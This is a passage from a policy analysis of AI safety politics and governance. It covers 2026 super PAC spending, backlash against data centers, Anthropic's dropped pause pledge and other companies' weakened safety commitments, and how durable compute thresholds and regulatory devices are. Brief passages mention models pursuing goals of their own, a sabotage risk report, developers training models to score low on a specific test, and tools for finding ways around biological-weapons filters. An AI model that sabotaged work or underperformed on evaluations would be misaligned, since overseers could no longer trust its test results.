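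Public First says it spent over $63 million and that 10 of its 17 candidates won. Stan cites a tracker's total of $79 million for all AI super PAC spending on House and Senate seats. Public First must be counting some spending that the tracker leaves out, because otherwise only $16 million would remain for Leading the Future, which spent more than that on opposing Bores and on the general election.

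Win rates are even less reliable than totals, because a network can raise its rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, broke down the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which claimed a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Public First's 59% could be a good record or a poor one, depending on how many of its 17 candidates started as favorites. White also found that most of the money the crypto and AI industries together put into competitive races backed losers.

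Leading the Future may frighten legislators less than it did. It started with around $100 million in August 2025 and ended the elections with just over $20 million. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But a member of Congress with a safe seat still has reason to worry about a primary, where the networks did most of their spending.

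### Safety and data centers

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger over data centers helped shape key races. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

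Opposition to data centers is not always support for AI safety. A resident who objects to a data center's noise, water use or effect on electricity bills may be satisfied if the company builds it in another county. The developer can then train the same model there without testing it. A law that requires testing would not address those complaints either.

The two concerns overlap somewhat. The polling firm Cygnal found that 44% of voters expected new data centers to have a negative effect on the country, while 19% expected a positive one. In Cygnal's *Poll*, concern was strongest among voters worried about costs and control, and opposition had not grown most among those living closest to construction. Some of these voters evidently object to more than a building near their home. But PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that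 worry about the environment has also grown over the past year. Advocates who want testing have no particular reason to expect support from voters with that worry.

Opposition to data centers did not change many Republicans' votes either. Most Republicans told CBS News that they opposed a data center in their community, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A missing safety test affects voters less directly than a nearby data center, so it probably won't change their votes.

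### Whether to build a mass movement

Some advocates want to organize the public to close the gap between approval and priority, but they are starting from very little. A March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew a couple of hundred people at most, according to Transformer. Transformer also cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

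McCoy, of Humans First, argued that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the groups that take part will shape the law. He expects crowds to turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He traces these concerns to the same problem that worries safety advocates, a small set of billionaires building powerful systems with no guardrails. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination". He told those who refuse that they are "stuck".

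Leicht thinks an AI safety movement would do more harm than good. People join a movement for a particular demand and feel betrayed when its leaders change it, yet nobody knows which AI policies will be useful in two years. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Road safety campaigners could count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but supporters of AI safety have no similar measure. Leicht expects a movement to drift toward causes that are easier to explain, such as hostility to technology companies.

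He also worried about appearances. He thought senators saw the opposition to the moratorium as genuine because nobody could trace it to an organized campaign. Administration officials already watched where safety groups got their money and dismissed advice they could link to the field's big funders. If those funders paid for a movement, officials could dismiss genuine public concern too. Opponents would also blame moderate groups for whatever the movement's most extreme members did.

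In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted in the public chat of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer responded to the wider worry that warnings about AI could lead to violence by pointing to climate activism, where decades of warnings about catastrophe did not produce the violence against oil executives that one might have expected. It also argued that political organizing gives angry people an alternative to violence.

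Leicht's fear of drift looks justified, given that data centers dominated AI politics in 2026. His concern that demands go out of date seems less serious now. Supporters of AI rules have asked for outside testing since 2023, through several generations of models, and the signers of Bannon's letter asked for it too. A campaign for testing would not have to commit to a computing threshold or a particular model.

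He would prefer several narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency. His example is Encode, the youth organization that co-sponsored California's bills, which gained influence partly by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. Other groups could do the same for workers or artists. Getting them to agree would be difficult. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that little connects striking Hollywood writers, residents protesting a data center and researchers who write about the singularity.

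A campaign's choice of allies also determines who else will join. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends organizing in unions, churches and town halls, and among people in movements such as No Kings, which protests against Trump. Churches and town halls bring in voters of both parties, but a group that marches with No Kings will have trouble getting Bannon's allies to sign its next letter. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues for staying out of what it calls "hobby politics", such as immigration or the Middle East, because each unrelated position reduces a campaign's credibility with people who don't already agree. Export controls and liability are political too, but a safety campaign cannot avoid them.

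### Anthropic's money

Public First's opponents can say that one AI company is paying for a campaign to regulate the others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Sledge reported that the company has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of the money goes to elections. The gift may still support election spending indirectly, because a nonprofit whose other costs are covered can raise money elsewhere for elections.

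Horowitz was already calling Biden's order regulatory capture in early 2024, and taking money from a developer makes that charge easier to believe. Anthropic's money is also awkward for a coalition that needs Republicans, because Trump has attacked the company. Anthropic's aims sometimes differ from those of the advocates, who objected to the preemption clause in its October bill.

The defense of taking Anthropic's money is mostly practical. Andreessen and Horowitz alone gave the other side $50 million, and few people who want AI rules can give that much. Without Anthropic, candidates such as Bores would have had far less help against Leading the Future. Public First could ease some of the suspicion by publicly opposing a bill that Anthropic supports. Raising more of its money from other donors would also help, though that will take longer.

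### Whether safety becomes a Democratic cause again

The Democratic victory could recreate the problem that Leicht described in 2025. Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, and most Republicans supported by either AI network in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. The losers included candidates Public First had hoped would be its Republican allies. If Democrats now make AI safety one of their causes, the next Republican president may look for AI safety policies to revoke.

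Democrats can't pass laws alone for the next two years. People working on safety rules seem to know this, since they have kept cooperating with Republicans such as Representative Celeste Maloy and Senator Mike Rounds.

A party can make a law last without the other party's votes. No Republican voted for final passage of the Affordable Care Act in 2010, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017, when they held Congress and the White House. But the people who bought insurance through its marketplaces, about 24 million by 2025, knew what they would lose if it were repealed. If an AI safety law prevents an attack, the people it protects will not know that it helped them, so its supporters need votes from both parties more than the Affordable Care Act's supporters did.

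Much of the apparent bipartisan support for AI governance carries too little political risk to show that a coalition would hold. Green-Lowe asked for sponsors from both parties, but the AI bills of 2023 and 2024 had such sponsors and still failed. The senators who struck the moratorium were refusing to block state laws, which is easier than voting for a federal one. Better evidence would be a recorded vote in which many Republicans supported a binding duty on developers while Trump or the large companies opposed it. Democrats would have to show similar independence under a president of their own party, by insisting on tests that the White House found inconvenient. It would also help if legislators from both parties survived primaries in which a super PAC attacked them over such a vote.

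The limits on investment in Chinese technology come closest to this standard, because members of both parties voted for them at the start and they outlasted a change of president. No safety rule for American AI developers has yet received a vote on the Senate floor.

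## Whether company safety commitments last longer than executive action

A company can promise to test its models without waiting for the Senate to act, and a new president cannot revoke that promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the end of Biden's order did not undo the commitments companies had made to his White House. Advocates who want safety measures to survive elections might therefore do better to seek company commitments than executive orders.

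The opposite view is that companies keep promises only while doing so is easy. Anthropic weakened its main safety policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz wrote that many people now expected the company to make some effort, but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans". If those people are right, company promises depend on competition instead of elections, and may last no longer than executive action.

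### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They agreed to red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They also agreed to reward people for finding flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody had the job of checking whether they did.

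On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025.

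Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied safeguards to what a model could do. For example, if a model could help someone with modest resources make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months.

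### How well companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. They judged all 16 companies on what each had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and criterion. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

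The average company met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Anthropic got 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Companies did best where a promise suited their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only Anthropic described a program for detecting insider threats. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had arranged to share non-public information with the government, by letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models. On protecting model weights the average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

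This pattern fits the view that promises last longest when they take little effort to keep, but the low scores could have other explanations. Companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights, and some of the 16 hardly train their own models. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some high scores are also too generous, since companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labeling them. The evidence stops three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order, so the study cannot show whether companies became less careful afterward.

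Compliance with the Seoul commitments was incomplete too. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 companies that had published one against 65 weighted criteria. The scores were low. Much of the wording was too vague to tell whether a company had kept its commitments, and such commitments can last for years because nobody can prove they were broken.

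The most recent scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Eight of the nine companies were also graded in the previous edition, which Cumming (2025) had announced seven months earlier in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Four of the eight got lower grades in the new edition, and only Meta got a higher one.

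The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. These objections cast more doubt on the grades than on the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new frameworks.

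### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic removed its pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments are fairly modest, and include keeping its existing Level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Protecting model weights from theft by foreign governments used to be a future obligation for Anthropic and is now a recommendation to the industry.

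Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies ended. Second, the company cited an "anti-regulatory political climate". Third, it said that one company could hardly achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

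Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because it had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the clause in the policy's second version so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

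In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund describe this history and defend the change, although they disliked it at first. They think Anthropic had three options. It could pause as pledged and fall behind. It could keep the pledge but use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to play down the risk its models added. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they considered the most honest course. They also welcomed Anthropic's new commitments to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

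They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a public outcry, and they doubted that a report admitting to high risk would do the same. They also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

The timing gives critics a further argument, because Anthropic withdrew a safety obligation just as it was becoming harder to say that the obligation did not yet apply. On 10 February, the company said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold called AI R&D-4, meaning that they could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks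 later, the company abolished that threshold and kept only a higher one. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, even though it judged that the model had not crossed AI R&D-4.

Anthropic made a similar but smaller change on 14 May 2025, when it stopped requiring its Level 3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It applied Level 3 for the first time that same month.

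The policy did influence Anthropic's behavior when the cost was moderate. To meet Level 3, the company developed filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. In 2024 it also reported four minor failures to follow its own rules, including finishing a round of tests three days late. But Anthropic said it could adopt the Level 3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, and that this might not be true of higher levels. Its record therefore fits the view that companies keep their promises while they can afford to.

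### What other companies changed or missed

OpenAI's framework of 15 April 2025 lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, ensure the change does not raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from just copying a careless rival. But if every company adopted such a clause, the least careful developer could gradually lower the standards of all the others, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers feared.

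Other companies fell short of their promises without rewriting them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and published its model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments but still had no public safety framework in June 2026.

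| Promise | Made | Changed or broken | Who decided | Notice | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | Escape clause broadened in October 2024; pledge removed on 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Announcement on the day of the change | No pledge, but Anthropic says it remains free to pause |
| OpenAI: apply set safeguards to high-risk models | December 2023 | 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | New version of the framework | Clause on rivals still there in June 2026 |
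| Google DeepMind: pause at danger thresholds | May 2024 | By June 2026 | Google DeepMind | New version of the framework | Effectively void, in a reviewer's judgment |
| Meta: pause at danger thresholds | February 2025 | By June 2026 | Meta | New version of the framework | Weaker, in a reviewer's judgment |
| Google: report publicly on new models | July 2023 | March 2025 | Google | None in advance | Report came about three weeks late |
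| Mistral and Z.ai: publish a framework | May 2024 | Missed the February 2025 deadline | Each company | None | No framework in June 2026 |

In each case the company made the decision by itself. No regulator or court had to approve it.

### The policy reversal and competition

Some promises may have lapsed because the federal government lost interest after January 2025. The missed framework deadline and Google's late report both came within three months of the revocation. But companies had also been late under Biden, when governments were paying attention. After an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

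Companies changed their pause pledges mainly because of competition. Anthropic broadened its escape clause about three weeks before the 2024 election. OpenAI added its clause 85 days after Trump revoked the order, but its wording is about what other developers do. Anthropic dropped its pledge 400 days after the revocation. In a statement carried by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

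These causes are hard to separate completely. A safety promise puts a company at little disadvantage if it expects Congress to bind all its rivals soon, but at a lasting one if it expects no such law. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would encourage governments to require similar safeguards of everyone, and it said in February 2026 that federal discussion of safety had made little progress. The 2025 reversal probably made Anthropic's pledge harder to keep, so the pledge depended on federal policy, though indirectly and with a long delay. Less demanding promises, such as the agreements to let CAISI test models, survived the change of president.

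### Compared with the order's 448 days

Anthropic's pledge lasted 889 days, almost twice as long as Biden's order. The table compares the two on three measures and also includes the White House commitments.

| | 2023 order | White House commitments | Anthropic's pause pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in force | 448 days | More than three years, with no formal withdrawal known | 889 days |
| How fully people followed it | Agencies finished more than 100 tasks on time in the first year, by the White House's count; the rule for regular company reports stayed a draft | Companies met 53% of the criteria on average by the end of 2024 | No known case of Anthropic pausing because of it |
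| What happened on breach | Possible prosecution for refusing to report; no known case | Public criticism | Public criticism and lost trust |

Company commitments lasted longer than executive action, but that doesn't show that companies kept following them or left their terms unchanged. The White House commitments have no end date, and a company can ignore one without withdrawing it. A company could also argue that parts of them have ended because California's law covers some of the same issues. Anthropic can change what its policy requires while keeping it in force. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the ninth version and the fifth that year.

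The order appears to have a better compliance record than the companies' commitments, though agencies mostly had to write reports and guidelines, which is easier than securing model weights against spies. It also carried stronger formal penalties for violations. Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, willfully refusing to provide information can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would be too small to matter to a large developer, but its executives would take the threat of prison seriously.

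State laws that require large developers to follow their published frameworks have narrowed this difference. However, Anthropic addresses those laws partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which mainly covers models it has released to outsiders. A court might decide that the voluntary policy also counts as a published framework under those laws. Otherwise, Anthropic could break the policy's more ambitious promises without violating the laws.

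### Attempts in 2026 to harden the promises

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development if systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. It also warned that a company slowing down alone could make matters worse if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Within days, OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause. The Future of Life Institute objected that both companies would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, did so at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Neither company defined what would start or end a pause.

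Anthropic also gave outsiders more power to check its work. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The company still grades its own progress on its safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one goal it completed in October, almost three months early: an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. Finishing early is a good sign, but Anthropic chose the goal itself.

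On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, so no promise required it to hold the model back.

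Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, so investors evidently did not expect it to hurt the company much. People who work on AI safety were also increasingly critical of Anthropic at the time, which may have made waiting more attractive. A six-week delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required a year and its rivals kept releasing models.

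Amodei does not want to rely on voluntary action alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation alongside the steps Anthropic has already taken. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles include outside testing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development. Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments gave the public no way to verify compliance. Embedded evaluators could address this weakness if they were free to publish. If a law required every leading developer to admit them, no company could send away an evaluator who became too critical.

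## The objection that early AI rules should not be made durable

People who favor state laws, federal statutes or binding contracts all want AI safety rules to be hard to undo. Dean Ball thinks that could do lasting damage. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, he said "regulation invites path dependency". He was especially worried that a country would lock itself into a poor arrangement and so bring about the future it wanted to avoid.

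Ball's example was open-source AI. He worries that a few AI companies could become far too powerful, and he thinks freely available models might limit their power by spreading the technology. A safety law could make such models harder to release, which would help the largest companies. Ball conceded that open source might turn out to be terrible. Because nobody knows yet, he thinks governments can take small steps but not ambitious ones.

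### Why early mistakes are likely and hard to undo

Leicht's *A Moving Target* made a similar argument on 1 July 2025, the day the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. Its main example was the European Union's AI Act. EU lawmakers first concentrated on deployed systems, and added computing thresholds and pre-release duties when general-purpose models became more important. Developers then found other ways to improve their models, and officials had to adjust the rules again through a code of practice. Leicht opposed the moratorium, but he did not think anyone knew enough to write a comprehensive law.

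Leicht could not say when anyone would know enough, and he recognized that this is a serious problem for anyone who recommends waiting. No one can tell from chip purchases what developers will do with the chips, and effects on jobs or safety may become visible only after it is too late to act.

Ball described one technical change that could make a law less effective. Developers want models to learn new skills during use. If developers achieve this by giving models a much larger working memory, existing rules might still fit. If models instead update their own weights during use, a safety test before release would reveal much less about how a model behaves a month later.

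Lawmakers have made this kind of mistake before. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote to deal with home taping and which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Lawfare argued that a badly designed statute can also outlive its usefulness, because companies build their business around it and compliance work creates groups that want to keep it. Illinois's audit law could create such a group, since audit firms will earn money from it every year. Large developers might also defend rules that they can afford to follow but new rivals cannot.

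An executive order largely avoids this problem because the next president can revoke it in a day. The 2025 reversal eventually made room for what may be a better test, since Trump's June 2026 order selects models by what they can do rather than by how much computing power went into them. But that order came 498 days after the reversal, and Trump signed it because of Mythos, not because officials had studied the old threshold and found a better one.

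### Where the 10^26 threshold came from

The computing threshold in Biden's order is the best test of the objection, because several later laws copied it and developers' methods soon changed. An attendee at a White House briefing told TIME that Biden's officials set it at 10^26 operations to exclude the models of 2023 but probably cover the next generation. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, the most capable public model at the time, with a fifth of that amount.

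The computing power used for training had been doubling about every six months. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about 14 months, so developers should have reached the threshold around the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3 as the first model above it. Grok-3 was released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. No model in Epoch AI's data was therefore released above the threshold while the order was in force, though companies also had to report training they were only planning.

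| Model | Released | Estimated operations in training | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | Early 2025 | Less than 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | More than 10^26 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Probably Mythos 5 | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | Yes |

The last figure is a guess from a forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, whose writer thought GPT-5.5 might have used as much.

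### What the threshold missed

Two of the strongest models of early 2025 were below the threshold. This was typical: Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its computing power. Meanwhile Grok 4 was well above the threshold but not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

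The main reason was a change in training methods. Until 2024, developers used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, as for the later stages. Around September 2024, they found ways to use those later stages to teach models to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimated that this cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the later stages could get an equally good model by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on the later stages. A model that would once have needed 10^26 operations might now need only a little over 10^25.

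Developers can also give a finished model more computing power each time someone uses it, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives an example in which a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it had 10,000 times as much computing power in use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that neither Biden's order nor the EU's AI Act imposed any duties based on the computing power a model uses after training. He lists other ways to stay below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

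The threshold will soon also cover many models that are far from the most capable. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same abilities, but raise it to cover only the leading developers.

### How later rules reused it

California's SB 1047 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a training cost of more than $100 million as a second test. Winter and Bullock write that supporters probably added the cost test to reassure start-ups. Four months after the governor vetoed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. The law would have been out of date within months, and changing the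 figure would have required another bill.

SB 53 dropped the cost test but kept the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, and it applied most duties only to developers above a revenue threshold. New York adopted nearly the same definitions. Ball had tried to get the computing threshold removed, and he told 80,000 Hours that such thresholds would "age really poorly", but he still supported SB 53. The revenue threshold limits the harm from covering too many models, because a small company above 10^26 has few duties, but it doesn't help when a powerful model falls below 10^26.

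The EU chose a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Clark (2024) predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that officials would have to regulate far more companies than they expected. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably meet the threshold.

Trump's June 2026 order replaced computing power with a classified test of cyber abilities as the standard for which models are covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model." The NSA makes the final decision on which models qualify, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Officials can therefore change the standard without a new order.

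### Keeping the duty and changing the details

Advocates can reply that the threshold became outdated but the duties attached to it did not. A duty to report serious incidents makes sense whether a model became dangerous through pre-training or through later reasoning training. Legislators could put that duty in a statute and let a regulator decide which models it covers. The Institute for Law & AI took this view in its comments on a draft report that California had commissioned, and described updating as "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy".

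Both sides agree on much of this. Leicht supports rules on transparency, whistleblowers and outside testing because they would be useful under almost any technical approach. He doubts that such rules can be expanded into a full answer, since any stronger rule has to depend on technical details. He also thinks it is bad politics to call AI the riskiest technology ever and then propose only minor measures.

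In *Radical Optionality*, written for the same institute, Winter and Bullock start from the uncertainty that worries Ball but want governments to do more about it. They argue that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody can predict its risks in detail, and that its military uses will eventually force governments to oversee it. Because building a competent regulator takes years, they say governments should avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to write good ones.

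They would start by requiring companies to report to the government, protecting whistleblowers, hiring experts, and giving CAISI a statutory basis and more money. These measures put little burden on companies. They estimate that Biden's draft reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Making such a rule durable would do very little harm even if it turned out to be pointless. They also opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI rules, because Congress passes so few laws that it would have been unlikely to lift the ban later.

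Winter and Bullock's weakest assumption is that a government with the capacity to act will use it. CAISI had testing experience, for example, but Trump's June 2026 order gave it no formal role. Winter and Bullock also take seriously the danger that a government will go too far, and they chose not to recommend broader emergency powers partly because of how the Pentagon had treated Anthropic.

### What each device costs

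Legislators have four main ways to let a rule change without repealing it. Each gives opponents a way to weaken the rule.

| Device | Example | If nobody acts | How an opponent could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates by an agency | The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold | The old number stays | Raise it until few models qualify |
| Scheduled review | A California agency recommends changes to SB 53's definitions every year | The old definitions stay | Ignore the recommendations |
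| Expiry date | The House Science bill's section on CAISI would lapse after five years | The section ends | Block renewal |
| Trigger | Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to get an outside safety judgment would begin a year after officials first license an assessor | The duty never begins | License nobody |

Letting an agency update the rules is the fastest option. The Commission can act without a vote of the full European Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). But a change that looks technical can severely weaken a rule. Raising a training-compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP would exempt both Grok-3 and Grok 4. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which would protect small companies from a zealous regulator but would not stop a hostile one from exempting the models the law was meant to cover. Winter and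 Bullock add that agencies answer less directly to voters than legislators do, and that the Supreme Court has recently limited how much power Congress can delegate to them.

An automatic formula would take the choice away from officials. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU's act has no such formula. That may be fortunate. If Biden's order had doubled its threshold every six months, in line with the trend its drafters knew, the threshold would have reached about 7 × 10^27 by December 2026. This is more than five times the highest estimate in the table of models above, so the order would have exempted them all.

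Scheduled reviews do the least harm to durability because the rule stays in force if nobody acts, but for the same reason they may achieve little. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency has often missed this deadline, and environmental groups have had to sue to make it finish.

Expiry dates are the most dangerous for a rule's supporters because opponents only have to prevent a renewal vote, rather than pass a repeal as they would with an ordinary statute. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994 and did not renew the ban when it expired in 2004. If supporters had a 70% chance of winning each renewal, a law that expired every three years would have a 34% chance of lasting twelve years.

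Triggers, which bring rules into force only once a condition is met, appeal to people who want strong rules ready for a future danger, and Winter and Bullock include them among their flexible rules. Leicht thinks they work badly in practice. He argues that companies cannot plan if a panel of experts decides when the condition is met, and that developers can train a model to score low if the law relies on a specific test. He adds that legislators get little credit for a law with no immediate effect. Anthropic gave unclear test results as one reason for dropping its pledge to pause, which supports his point about measurement.

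Drafters can reduce these drawbacks by specifying what happens if officials do nothing. Biden's order did this well in its section on foreign customers of cloud companies. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), it told the Commerce Secretary to decide which models could help cyberattackers and to "revise that determination as necessary and appropriate". Until the Secretary decided, the order used a default based on 10^26 operations and the size of the computing cluster. The same approach would strengthen the FRONTIER Act. If officials had licensed no assessor after a year, the Act could require the largest developers to hire any independent body that met criteria written into the statute. A hostile administration would then have to change the rule in public instead of just failing to license assessors.
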